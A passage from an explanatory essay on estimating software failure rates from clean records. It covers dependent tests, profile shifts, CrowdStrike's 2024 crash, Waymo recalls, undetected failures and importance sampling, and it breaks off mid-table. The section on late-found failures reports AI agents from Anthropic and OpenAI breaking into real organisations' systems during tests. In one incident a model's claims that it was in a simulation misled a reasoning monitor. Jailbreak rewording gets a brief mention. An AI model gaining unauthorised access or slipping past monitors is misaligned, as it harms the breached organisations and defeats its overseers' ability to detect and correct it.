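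If an assessor knew that λ was 0.9, 3,000 clean demands would support a 95% bound of about one in 100, instead of the one in 1,000 that independent tests would support. But a record without failures contains no information about whether failures cluster, so the assessor has to start with a prior belief about λ, just as with the pfd.

### A small doubt about independence

Salako and Zhao worked out the worst case for an assessor who mostly believes that test results are independent but isn't certain. Their example uses a bound of 10⁻⁴ on the probability of failure on demand (pfd), the target for Sizewell B's hardwired backup. Three hypothetical assessors all expect a pfd of 10⁻⁴ on average, but before testing they are 60%, 63% and 83% confident that the pfd is within the bound. Each gives a 5% probability to failures clustering and another 5% to failures and successes alternating more than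 chance would produce.

As clean tests accumulate, the assessors' confidence in the bound approaches certainty if they ignore these doubts. If they allow for the doubts and take the worst case, their confidence rises much as before at first, then more slowly, until it peaks and falls towards zero. The decline comes entirely from the 5% belief in clustering, because the possibility of alternating results has no visible effect.

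More success can reduce confidence. If tests are independent, a system with any fixed pfd above zero will eventually fail, so a very long clean record is improbable even for a good system. But a system with a pfd just above 10⁻⁴ and λ equal to 1 has a 0.9999 chance of a clean record of any length, so it eventually becomes the best remaining explanation, however small its prior probability. In practice, such a record could come from a test generator that produces only easy cases or a checker that misses failures.

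Few assessors would hold this worst prior themselves. It assumes that the tests are perfectly dependent if the system is bad but not if it is good, and anyone who suspects a faulty test generator should suspect it in both cases. The eventual fall to zero is therefore better read as a warning than a forecast. Salako and Zhao's practical advice still holds that when the worst case starts to diverge from the independent one, the assessor should investigate the test procedure before running more tests.

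The effect can be large long before confidence approaches zero. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* gives an example in which a system that cannot be fault-free passes 100,000 tests. If the tests are independent, the 99% bound on its pfd is 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. A prior belief of only 0.35% that failures cluster raises the bound to 0.1, about 2,000 times higher. A system with a pfd of 10⁻⁵ has only a 37% chance of passing 100,000 independent tests, whereas a system with a pfd of 0.1 and λ equal to 1 has a 90% chance. The clean record raises the probability of clustering from 0.35% to roughly 1%, just enough to rule out 99% confidence in any smaller bound.

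Clean tests support a bound more strongly when the system may be fault-free. The same paper considers a reactor protection system that an assessor is 70% confident contains no faults. As clean tests accumulate, confidence in a bound of 10⁻⁴ keeps rising towards a ceiling, which is about 93% if the assessor gives clustering a 5% probability. More tests of the same kind will not raise this ceiling, because a perfect program and a bad one with perfectly dependent tests would produce the same clean record.

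A few failures can, surprisingly, help build confidence, because a record with both failures and successes rules out λ = 1. At that value, the system would fail either on every demand or on none. In the paper's example of a fleet of driverless cars, confidence can eventually approach certainty after some failures, but this takes far more driving.

### Extending use in stages

The argument for certifying new aircraft six months at a time, from *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, rests on a simple formula. If p is the probability that the software is fault-free, and q is its chance of failing on each flight if it is not, the chance of n flights without failure is

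p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ.

Only the second term shrinks as n grows. If certifiers are 90% confident that the software is fault-free, the chance of a clean lifetime is at least 90%, however long the lifetime.

Clean flights improve the near-term prediction considerably. With p at 90% and 1,000 clean flights, the chance that the next 1,000 will also be clean is at least 97.4%, even for the worst possible q. An observer with no prior knowledge would put it at 50%. For the next 10,000 flights after the same 1,000, the bound is 92.7%. For a given p, the bound depends on the ratio of future flights to past ones, so 2,000 clean flights support the same 97.4% for another 2,000. An operator willing to accept a risk of just under 3% at each stage could keep doubling the total number of flights.

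In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) call this process confidence bootstrapping and develop it for driverless cars. They define a confidence horizon as the amount of further operation after which the risk of a mishap would reach an agreed limit. Each period without a mishap extends the horizon, but a larger fleet reaches it sooner. If ten vehicles drove for a year without a mishap and the resulting horizon equalled their total distance, forty vehicles driving at the same rate would reach it in three months. Bishop and colleagues therefore use the horizon to decide how fast a fleet may grow.

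Expanding the fleet in stages helps because a fault that causes frequent failures will probably appear while the fleet is small, and the operator can then stop. It does not make a faulty system safer, and a very rare failure may still appear only when the fleet is large. Staging also cannot justify its own first step. In the 80% example, the worst-case chance of failure on the first demand was one in five, so the people exposed at that point depend on other evidence, such as simulation or trials with a human ready to take over. Each stage must also resemble the earlier ones, and *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) sets out the extra assumptions an assessor must make when the context changes.

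### A prior that nobody can check

Critics can fairly object that the effect of prior evidence depends on a belief nobody can verify. Bishop and colleagues report that prior confidence can reduce the fatality-free miles driverless cars would need to show that they match human drivers from 275 million to 69 million, but only if the assessor starts out 90% confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than the target. The 69 million miles then raise confidence in meeting the target only from 90% to 95%. An assessor who started at 80% would need about 144 million miles, and one who started at 50% would need about 273 million, almost the full 275 million.

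It would take some 30 billion failure-free miles of driving to verify the initial belief that the failure rate is about one in ten billion miles. The case for that belief must therefore come from the car's design. That case is weak for driverless cars because they rely on machine learning, which undermines the established methods for verifying conventional software. Salako and Muhammad accept that the stated beliefs will strongly influence the result when targets are very demanding.

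In its defence, conservative Bayesian inference at least makes its dependence on prior belief visible. Anyone who claims more than the record supports is relying on some prior belief, as the regulators of Sizewell B were. The method requires the assessor to state that belief as one or two numbers, so a critic who thinks 90% is too generous can put in 80% and see the required distance double. With a uniform prior, the decisive assumption is harder to see because it lies in the shape of the distribution.

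This is a good argument for the method, but it doesn't show that 90% is right. Past systems could provide some evidence. In their paper on inevitable doubt, Bishop and colleagues suggest that companies and regulators study how often safety claims have proved wrong, and how badly. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* proposes asking certifiers how many out of 100 systems that met a given set of requirements would ever fail because of a particular kind of fault, and counting the systems in service that have never failed this way. The paper acknowledges weaknesses in both approaches. They are also much easier to apply to aircraft software, which has decades of certified systems, than to a new kind of system with no such history.

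## Why does the bound not carry over to inputs the record did not contain?

Every bound so far, however favourable the prior, depends on future demands coming from the same operational profile as past ones. If the profile changes, any rise in the failure rate depends on how much more often inputs in the failure region arrive, and we can't tell from a clean record which inputs those are.

### How much the failure rate can grow

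The pfd is the share of the operational profile that falls in the failure region. Let P(x) be the share of input x in the old profile and Q(x) its share in the new one. If no input becomes more than W times as frequent, then Q(x) ≤ W · P(x) for every x, and adding up the inputs in the failure region gives

new pfd ≤ W × old pfd.

If a clean record supports a bound of one in a million on the failure rate, and no input more than doubles in frequency, the new bound is two in a million.

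The condition has to hold for every input, because nobody knows which ones cause failures. Broad categories can hide a large change. If a town's bakeries start work an hour earlier, the bakers will move their alarms from 03:30 to 02:30. A log that only separates day alarms from night alarms will show no difference, although alarms for 02:30 may have gone from one in a million to one in ten.

When a new kind of input appears, P(x) is zero and Q(x) is not, so no finite W exists. For example, the office worker's alarm went off on time on 3,650 mornings, but that record is compatible with any probability of failure on demand from 0 to 1 for alarms set for 02:30.

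An operator who can limit how many of the demands are new still gets a bound, though a weak one. Say 99% of demands follow the old profile and 1% are of new kinds. In the worst case the program fails on all the new ones, so the new pfd is at most

0.99 × old pfd + 0.01.

Three million clean demands support a 95% bound of one in a million under the old profile, but under the new mix the bound is just over one in 100. Bringing the new bound below 1% requires testing the new kinds of input, because more testing on the old profile will not do it.

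### From once in 27 years to once a day

If a program's failure region makes up 10⁻⁷ of its demands, the chance that a million demands all miss the region is (1 − 10⁻⁷)^1,000,000, or about 90%. At a thousand demands a day, a million demands take just under three years, so the program will probably run that long without a failure. On average, it will fail about once in 27 years.

Then a new customer starts sending a file format that earlier customers rarely used, and the share of inputs that fall in the failure region rises to 10⁻³. The program now fails once in a thousand uses, or once a day. W is 10,000, so multiplying the old 95% bound of three in a million by W gives 3%, which is correct but too loose to be useful.

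An operator who compares the old and new profiles as a whole could easily overlook this change, because only one demand in a thousand is different. The failure rate has nevertheless gone up ten-thousandfold.

Comparing the profiles input by input is better, but it works only for inputs that the record contains. If a kind of input never appeared in a million demands, its share of the old demands could have been between zero and about three in a million, at 95% confidence. If it makes up one in a thousand of the new demands, W is at least 333 and may be infinite.

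### When somebody chooses the inputs

An attacker can choose demands from the failure region. If a program crashes on one in ten million of the images its ordinary users send, someone who finds or constructs such an image can send it every time, and the pfd on those demands is 1. To allow for this, W would have to be ten million, which makes W times the old pfd equal to 1. Every program satisfies a bound of 1, so the record no longer limits the risk. Only evidence that the failure region is empty, such as a proof or a test of every possible input, would bound the pfd under attack.

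An attacker trying images at random would need ten million attempts on average to find the small failure region, but one who learns from each attempt, as some testing tools do, may need far fewer. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, studied fuzzers, which test software by running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Some fuzzers alter inputs blindly, while guided fuzzers keep any input that reaches new code and build on it. On the database program SQLite, the average chance that the next input would reach new code was about 0.01% with blind fuzzing and 9.6% with guided fuzzing. Reaching new code is not the same as causing a failure, but the difference of roughly 950 times suggests how little we can infer about a guided search from a random one.

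An attacker also needs to succeed only once. Someone who wants a language model to answer a request it normally refuses can keep rewording the request, then publish the wording that worked. Millions of ordinary conversations without a harmful answer provide hardly any evidence about how the model will respond to that wording.

Companies can hire people to attack a system and record how long they take to succeed. That time is useful evidence, but it depends on those people's skill and effort, and the next attacker may know a better method.

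### Estimating how much is still unseen

If nobody is choosing the inputs, a log can show how much of its own profile it has missed. The missing mass is the total probability, under the sampled profile, of the kinds of input that have not yet appeared. The usual estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, is

missing mass ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of inputs).

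For example, engineers might sort 100,000 encounters from a driverless car's log into kinds, such as a cyclist at a roundabout in the rain. If 40 kinds appear exactly once, the estimated missing mass is 40/100,000, or 0.04%, and about four of the next 10,000 encounters should be of a kind not in the log. The engineers don't need to know how many kinds there are to make this estimate.

Comparing one randomly chosen encounter with the other 99,999 in the log shows why this works. Its kind is missing from the others only if that kind appeared exactly once in the log, which is true of 40 of the 100,000 encounters. This can also be shown algebraically. A kind with probability p appears exactly once in n independent draws with probability n · p · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing by n and summing over all kinds gives Σ p · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, which is exactly the expected missing mass after n − 1 draws.

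The estimate depends on what counts as a kind. After 300 good nights, the baker could count all the alarms as one kind, 02:30. Then no kind has appeared exactly once, so the estimated missing mass is zero. If the baker instead counts each combination of date and time as a kind, there are 300 kinds with one alarm each, and the estimate is 100%. The baker could not predict the bad night in spring from either figure. The estimate is informative only if inputs of the same kind make the program behave in the same way.

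Missing mass also differs from the chance of failure. If all 100,000 encounters in the car's log went well, the 95% zero-failure bound is 0.003%, much lower than the missing mass of 0.04%. Both figures can be right because most new kinds of encounter may be harmless, and the car did handle its first encounter with every kind in the log. As long as the profile stays the same, the zero-failure bound covers unseen kinds too, weighted by how often they will occur. But if the car moves to a city with long, snowy winters, far more than 0.04% of its encounters may be new, and neither figure applies.

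### Residual risk in software testing

Software testers use the same estimate to decide when to stop. If they have found no bugs, they want to know the residual risk, the chance that the next test input will trigger one. They can't measure this directly, so they estimate the chance that the next input will reach new code. The established method is to count the sections of code that exactly one input has reached and divide by the number of inputs.

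Lee and Böhme show that using this count can make the estimate far too high, because a single input often reaches many sections at once. In their hypothetical example, the 100th input enters a rarely used part of the program, and the number of sections reached by only one input jumps from 4 to 1,021. The estimate rises from 0.04 to 10.21, but a probability cannot exceed 1. They instead count the inputs that reached at least one such section, adapting a method that Ma and Chao had developed for other data. That number rises from two to three, and the estimate from 0.02 to 0.03.

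The correction works well on real programs. In one 24-hour test of the font library FreeType, 59 inputs had reached a total of 425 sections of code that no other input reached. When the fuzzer ran as many inputs again as in the whole test, 58 of them reached new code. The corrected estimate of 59 was almost exactly right, while the old estimate of 425 was about seven times too high. Overestimating is cautious but wastes time. On SQLite, the chance of reaching new code fell to one in a thousand after about six minutes on average. Testers waiting for that level would have stopped after seven minutes using the corrected estimate, and after nearly six hours using the old one.

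Even the corrected estimate is usually much higher than the chance of finding a bug, because most new code works. In four programs where the researchers could count the bugs, the estimate was about 40 to 350 times too high.

The estimate can also be too low. The alarm app runs the same few lines every night, so a tester who sets 02:30 alarms on random dates will soon stop reaching new code, and the estimate will fall towards zero while the fault remains. Lee and Böhme's theory allows for this by treating each bug as something new that a test can discover, but testers who have found no bugs can count only the new code they reach.

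The estimate also applies only to the profile that produced the tests. A fuzzer's inputs are mostly garbled files that no customer would send, so an estimate for its next input does not apply to the next customer's. The profile can also change within a single test run, because a guided fuzzer adjusts it each time it finds something new. Lee and Böhme tried one existing method for guided fuzzing on eight programs, and in all eight it underestimated the chance of reaching new code by a factor of at least 100. Their own method overestimated that chance, which is the safer error, by a factor of around 30 on average.

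### Reusing a record after the context changes

Operators who take a system into a new setting often either reuse all of their old evidence or throw it away. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, which appeared in August 2026, proposes a way to count some of it. The paper's example is a driverless car that has driven in a city during autumn and winter and will now drive there in spring and summer, with the same software. The method is conservative Bayesian inference, which here needs three beliefs from the assessor:

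- 80% confidence that the car fails in at most one in 10,000 winter scenarios, where a scenario is a short stretch of driving;
- 80% confidence that the same is true in summer;
- 90% confidence that summer is no worse than winter.

Weather and traffic data can inform the last belief. In the example, adverse scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving.

The assessor wants to know how confident to be that the car fails in at most one in 1,000 summer scenarios. The paper gives a worst-case confidence of 84.4% after 200 clean summer scenarios with no winter evidence. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises this to 89.9%. The paper estimates that 1,000 winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones, so each winter scenario is worth roughly an eighth of a summer one.

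These figures appear to be too favourable. The following prior satisfies all three beliefs:

| Prior probability | Failure probability in winter | Failure probability in summer |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 0 | just over 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | just over 1 in 1,000 | just over 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | 1 (always fails) | 1 in 10,000 |

With this prior and 200 clean summer scenarios, Bayes' rule gives a confidence of 82.7% without winter evidence and 84.7% with 1,000 clean winter scenarios. Both are below the published values, which are meant to be the lowest possible. With 10,000 clean winter scenarios, the confidence drops to 75.5%, because the car in the second row never fails in winter and a longer clean winter record makes that car more probable.

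The bound therefore depends mostly on the belief that summer is no worse than winter, which is hard to check. A lower share of adverse scenarios supports this belief only if the assessor already knows which conditions the car handles badly. Rain and darkness are obvious candidates, but the fault might involve crowds of cyclists, which are rare in January. The paper leaves changes to the software itself for future work.

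### CrowdStrike's unused field

On 19 July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks around the world. The company's root-cause analysis, published that August, traces the crash to an input field that no earlier update had used.

CrowdStrike's software monitors each computer for suspicious activity, following rules that the company sends out in small files. In February 2024, the company introduced a type of rule that could check 21 fields, but the code that supplied the data mistakenly provided only 20 values. In the tests, and in the four updates of this type that went out in March and April, the 21st field contained a wildcard, which accepts anything, so the software never tried to read the missing value. On 19 July, one of the new rules required a specific value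 in that field. When the software tried to read it, it read memory past the end of the list and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike had a program to check new rules before release, but that program was also written as if there would be 21 values.

The earlier updates had run on millions of computers. If each update had reached 8.5 million, together they would have produced 34 million clean demands, and the rule of three would give a 95% bound of about one failure in 11 million. But none of those demands used the 21st field. Every computer then received the new rule in the same file, so the share of demands that used the field went from zero to 100% at once. One test with a specific value in that field would have been better evidence about the new rule than the whole record.

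### Waymo's safety record and its recalls

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has a safety record that is large by any measure, whereas CrowdStrike's was large only if every computer counted separately. In June, Waymo (2026) reported that its cars had driven more than 220 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of March, with 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had in the same places. The record does include failures, since Waymo's estimate that it avoided 47 such crashes implies that its cars had about three, compared with about 50 for human drivers.

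Yet between December 2025 and November 2026 Waymo issued at least five recalls for dangerous behaviour in particular situations. It reported the first three to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

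The December recall concerned school buses and was caused by a change in the program. Waymo's cars already had a feature for getting out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what others on the road would do. The software then classified some cars that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and they drove on while its stop arm was still out. The factor W could not have covered this, because it accounts only for changes in the inputs to a fixed program.

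Waymo had updated every affected car by 17 November 2025, but the incidents continued. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of a January 2026 case in which a car in Austin stopped for a bus and prompted a remote worker to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles, none identified as Waymo's, also passed the bus. In November, the regulator began to examine whether the software fix had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the fix. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

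The May recall followed a single event on 20 April 2026, when an empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove into it. While working on a permanent fix, Waymo kept its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. This changed the profile so that the cars would meet fewer floods, but it left the program as it was.

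Freeway construction zones were new inputs. Waymo began carrying passengers on California's freeways only in November 2025, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, so the record to March 2026 included less than five months of that service. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo then stopped freeway driving, updated the software and began to resume on 25 June.

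Waymo's cars continued to enter closed lanes, with eight doing so between 1 October and 6 November, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese report on the company's latest filings. On 6 November, Waymo narrowed the conditions in which its cars could operate, but three more entered a construction zone three days later. California barred the company from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling its driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard", according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. Waymo then suspended freeway service in its other US markets and, on 19 November, filed two more recalls.

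One of these covers the closed lanes, and the other covers a car that had correctly stopped for a police officer directing traffic by hand. Passing vehicles hid the officer from view, and when they had gone the car set off without permission and hit another vehicle. The car recognised the signal but did not keep obeying it once the officer was out of sight. The first half of this encounter would have passed a test of whether the car recognises hand signals.

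None of this refutes Waymo's comparison with human drivers. The company reported no collisions in the school bus events or in the closed lanes that autumn, so these events would not have added to its injury count. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports, from the newspaper's own analysis of federal data, that Waymo's crash rate per mile was falling. A passenger who wants to know whether a typical trip is safer with Waymo than with a human driver can reasonably rely on the average.

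The risk to a road worker behind a row of cones depends on how often the cars drive into the closures they come across. The 13 events of April and May fell within 38 days, in which the fleet would have driven about 22 million miles at the pace Waymo reported in June. That is one event in roughly 1.7 million miles, but the mileage doesn't show how many closures the cars came across. The cars drove into one closure in a thousand if they came across 13,000, and one in ten if they came across only 130.

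## How do discarded systems and undetected failures make a record look cleaner?

Even when a system's tests match its future use, its record can make it look safer than it is. Developers may have kept only the systems that passed, or the system may have failed without anybody noticing. The rule of three needs a correction in both cases. In the first, an assessor has to know how many systems the developers tried, and in the second, what share of failures they would have noticed.

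### Keeping only the systems that passed

Suppose a company has 100 programs, and each fails on one demand in 100. Each has about a 5% chance of completing 300 demands without failure, so about five will pass a 300-demand test. The company withdraws the other 95 and advertises the five, which have 1,500 clean demands between them. A customer using the rule of three would put the five programs' failure rate below one in 500, but it is still one in 100.

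This is survivorship bias, and including the records of the withdrawn programs would correct it. If each program stopped at its first failure, all 100 together would have handled about 9,500 demands and failed about 95 times, which gives the correct rate of about 1 failure per 100 demands.

Selection can also work as intended. If half of the programs failed once in 100 demands and the other half once in 100,000, about 52 would pass, and about 50 of those would come from the more reliable half. Each program that passed would have the same record as before, 300 demands without a failure. The customer can tell the two situations apart only by learning how many programs the company tried.

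The simplest remedy is to choose one program and test it afresh, ignoring the demands it has already passed. A program that fails once in 100 demands has a 95% chance of failing at least once in another 300. The company has to choose the program before the new test, because if it retests all five and keeps any that pass, the chance that at least one passes is 22%.

A company that can't run a fresh test can use a stricter bound from the start. If it tries k programs, the chance that at least one program with a failure rate of p or worse completes n demands without failing is at most k(1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this limit to 0.05 gives a bound on the failure rate of about ln(20k)/n. This is the familiar 3/n for one program and 7.6/n for 100, so with 100 programs, 300 clean demands support a bound of about one in 40 instead of one in 100.

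Developers who repair a program after each failure are also trying several versions, one after another. After a repair, they can restart the count of demands, or they can keep the failure in the count and assume the repair changed nothing. Salako and Muhammad note that keeping the failure is more conservative. Suppose a program fails once in its first 100 demands, and the repaired version then completes 2,900 without failure. Restarting the count gives a 95% upper bound on the probability of failure per demand of about one in 970, while counting one failure in 3,000 demands gives about one in 630. The second figure is too cautious if the repair worked, but the developers need evidence that it did before they can use the first.

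### Failures that nobody notices

Let d be the chance that somebody notices a failure when it happens. A demand then produces a noticed failure with probability p · d, and the chance of seeing none in n demands is (1 − pd)ⁿ. The rule of three therefore limits pd to 3/n, and the 95% bound on the failure rate itself is

p ≤ 3/(nd).

If people notice only one failure in ten, 3,000 demands without an observed failure support a bound of one failure per 100 demands, not one per 1,000.

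| Share of failures noticed (d) | 95% bound after 3,000 demands with no observed failure | Such demands needed for a bound of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 500 | 6,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 100 | 30,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 10 | 300,000 |
| 0% | none | no number is enough |

The formula assumes that every failure has the same chance of being noticed, which is rarely true. Staff using a program that summarises patients' medical letters will notice every crash, but they may never notice when it leaves out a drug allergy. If one in ten failures of earlier programs was a crash, d would average 0.1. But a new program that never crashed and left out every allergy would have a clean log for as long as it ran. An assessor who cares about allergies needs d for missing allergies, not the average over all failures.

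Testers can measure d by planting failures and counting how many a check catches. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) describes such a test on AI agents that extract values from technical datasheets. In 50 runs, the agent lacked either the tools for navigating the datasheet or the tools for cross-checking the value, and its final answer was set to one that would pass. A check of the answer alone flagged none of these runs, while a check of how the agent had worked flagged all 50.

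Clean results from the first check would not have been evidence against this kind of failure, however many there were. The second check did much better, with a perfect score over 50 runs, but those runs covered only 25 different claims. If those count as 25 independent trials, a perfect score is still consistent with the check missing up to 11% of such failures.

The score also applies only to failures like the planted ones. The production version of the service has an extra check that looks up each quoted value in its source, but the check raises a flag only if the lookup tool returns an error. If the tool works but cannot find the value, the check raises no flag.

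### Near misses and interventions

A near miss is a dangerous error that happens to cause no harm, such as a car running a red light at an empty junction. Suppose one in 100 red-light violations leads to a crash. For someone who counts only crashes, d is 0.01, so 300,000 junctions without a crash support a bound of one violation per 1,000 junctions. If someone had checked the car's behaviour at every junction and found no violations, the bound would be one per 100,000.

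Sometimes a person prevents the harm. If the baker's partner is always awake by 02:30 and wakes the baker whenever the phone stays silent, the baker will never be late for work. That record reflects the app and the partner together, so it can't be used to predict what will happen on a night when the partner is away.

Safety drivers also make the records of driverless cars look cleaner. Suppose a car drives a million miles without a crash, and its safety driver takes over 20 times. Counting only crashes gives a 95% upper bound of three crashes per million miles. But if five of the takeovers prevented a crash, the car would have crashed about five times without its driver. Counting all 20 takeovers as failures would overstate the risk, because drivers sometimes take over when they don't need to.

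To find out which interventions mattered, engineers have to work out what would have happened without them. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes how to do this for a safety monitor, a program that can override the manoeuvre a car has planned. If the monitor brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented one or been unnecessary. Engineers can use the data from just before the braking to simulate the original manoeuvre, including how other road users might have responded. The answer depends on how realistic the simulation is. The paper's calculations leave out near misses and assume that engineers have labelled every outcome correctly.

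### When the log omits the type of failure

A log may record that the monitor failed but not whether it raised a false alarm, such as braking for a plastic bag, or missed a real danger. Salako and Muhammad model each decision as a false alarm with probability P, a missed danger with probability Q, or a correct decision otherwise. The assessor wants an upper bound on the total failure rate, P + Q.

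The example again uses conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor starts with 90% confidence that P + Q is at most 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰, and is certain that neither P nor Q is below 10⁻¹⁵. As long as the monitor has not failed, the same number of clean decisions gives 95% confidence whether or not the log would have shown the type of any failure.

After one failure, knowing its type makes a large difference. Suppose the monitor makes 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions and then fails once. An assessor who doesn't know the type of failure needs about 10¹⁰ more correct decisions to regain 95% confidence in the same bound, while one who knows it needs about 10¹³. If 10,000 cars each made ten decisions a second around the clock, the first assessor would wait a little over a day and the second more than three years.

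An assessor who knows how the monitor failed has to wait longer than one who knows only that it failed. Suppose the failure was a false alarm. The informed assessor's worst prior includes a good monitor that raises a false alarm only once in 10¹⁵ decisions and otherwise fails by missing dangers, and a bad monitor that raises false alarms about 100,000 times as often. A single false alarm is therefore strong evidence that the monitor is the bad one. For the less informed assessor, a failure barely distinguishes the two monitors, because their total failure rates are nearly the same.

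If the assessor sets a minimum only for the total P + Q, the worst prior can include a good monitor that never raises false alarms. One false alarm then rules out the good monitor, and no number of correct decisions will restore the assessor's confidence. Evidence that similar monitors make both kinds of error would exclude this extreme belief, but the example shows that a worst-case calculation can be too optimistic if the data lack detail. When the error types are missing, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every possible combination of types and using the lowest.

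### Failures found months later

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 23 July, Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests. By the next day, it had found three incidents, dating back to April, in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic reported these findings on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). O'Neill and Ghaffary, in *Anthropic AI models hacked 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reported for Bloomberg that neither Anthropic nor the organisations had noticed the intrusions.

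Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found that six had led to a breach. Before the search, it knew of none, so the rule of three would have given a 95% upper bound of about one in 47,000. The rate found was about one in 23,500, twice that bound. The runs were not fully independent, since four of the six were attempts at the same task, but the bound failed mainly because the probability of detecting a breach, d, had been close to zero.

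The search had also overlooked a set of transcripts, the written logs of each run. In August, Anthropic found a fourth breach among them, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found the four known incidents again, but no others as serious. This is reassuring, but finding all four known incidents is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a scan that catches only 47% of such incidents.

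Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the three main incidents. Its new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught this kind of behaviour. But monitors that review a model's written reasoning afterwards missed the incident that worried the company most. The model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation had misled the monitor. So d can be lowest for the most serious failures.

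The Australian government learned of another breach almost three months after it happened. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent obtained non-public files from a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traces the sequence from documents released in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of past training and evaluation runs. The company emailed the agency responsible for the portal on 10 September, and its staff first saw the email the next day.

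According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's delay and said the investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had not detected the breach. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

Near misses can give earlier warning if someone acts on them. OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that the company later admitted that early signs of misbehaviour "could have triggered an earlier response".

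Outsiders sometimes find such signs too. Outlook India's *In America, OpenAI's "Rogue" AI Agents Are Now Showing Up* reports that the research group Transluce found evidence of a failed attempt, apparently by an OpenAI agent, to hack a US Department of Education website. OpenAI was still investigating that attempt, but its wider review had already found other cases.

An assessor can allow for late discovery by leaving out the most recent part of a record. *An Estimation Method Using Periodic Inspection of Indicators* (2016) deals with systems whose hidden failures are found only at the next inspection. The inspection may show that at least one failure has occurred since the previous inspection, but not how many. This is enough for a clean record, because a reliable inspection that finds no sign of failure shows that none occurred in the whole interval. The time since the last inspection can't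 yet count as evidence, because any failures in it would still be hidden.

Leaving out recent months raises the bound most when use is growing quickly. If use of a service doubles every three months, more than half of a year's demands fall in the last three. If failures take up to three months to come to light, the assessor has to leave out those demands, which slightly more than doubles the bound. Three months would have been too short for Anthropic's January breach, which took about seven months to find. The longest delay on record may also be too short, because the record includes only failures that somebody eventually found.

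## How can tests estimate failures too rare to wait for?

A tester who chooses the inputs doesn't have to wait for dangerous ones to turn up. If the tester knows the operational profile well enough to calculate how often each input would arise in use, they can run dangerous inputs far more often than that and then correct the result for the difference. Engineers use this and related methods, mostly in simulation, to estimate failure rates too low for an ordinary test to measure. The estimates can be badly wrong even when the results look normal.

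### The cost of random testing

Suppose a drone meets one sideways gust on each flight. Measured in standard deviations, the gusts follow the standard normal distribution, a bell curve centred on zero, with positive values for gusts from the left and negative for gusts from the right. The drone crashes if the gust is above 5, which has a probability of about 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, or one flight in 3.5 million.

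The obvious way to estimate this probability is to simulate N flights with gusts drawn at random from the profile and divide the number of crashes by N. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, give the number of simulations needed for a relative error of ε:

N ≈ 1 / (p · ε²).

The precision of the estimate depends on how many crashes the tester sees. A count that averages 100 typically varies by about 10 from one test to the next, so an error of 10% requires about 100 crashes. If p is the chance of a crash on each flight, that takes about 100/p flights. For the drone, this is about 350 million simulated flights, or 11 years at one a second.

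By the rule of three, 3/p flights without a failure would be enough to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p. Measuring a failure rate of p to within 10% takes about 33 times as many flights.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, Q, under which failures are common. Each result then gets a weight,

w(x) = P(x) / Q(x),

where P is the real profile. An input that the tester draws a thousand times too often counts for a thousandth as much. The estimate is the average of w(x) · F(x) over all the draws, with F(x) again 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

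For the drone, the tester can move the centre of the bell curve from 0 to 5, so that half of the simulated flights crash. The weight is then e^(12.5 − 5x).

| Gust | Crash? | Weight | Contribution to the average |
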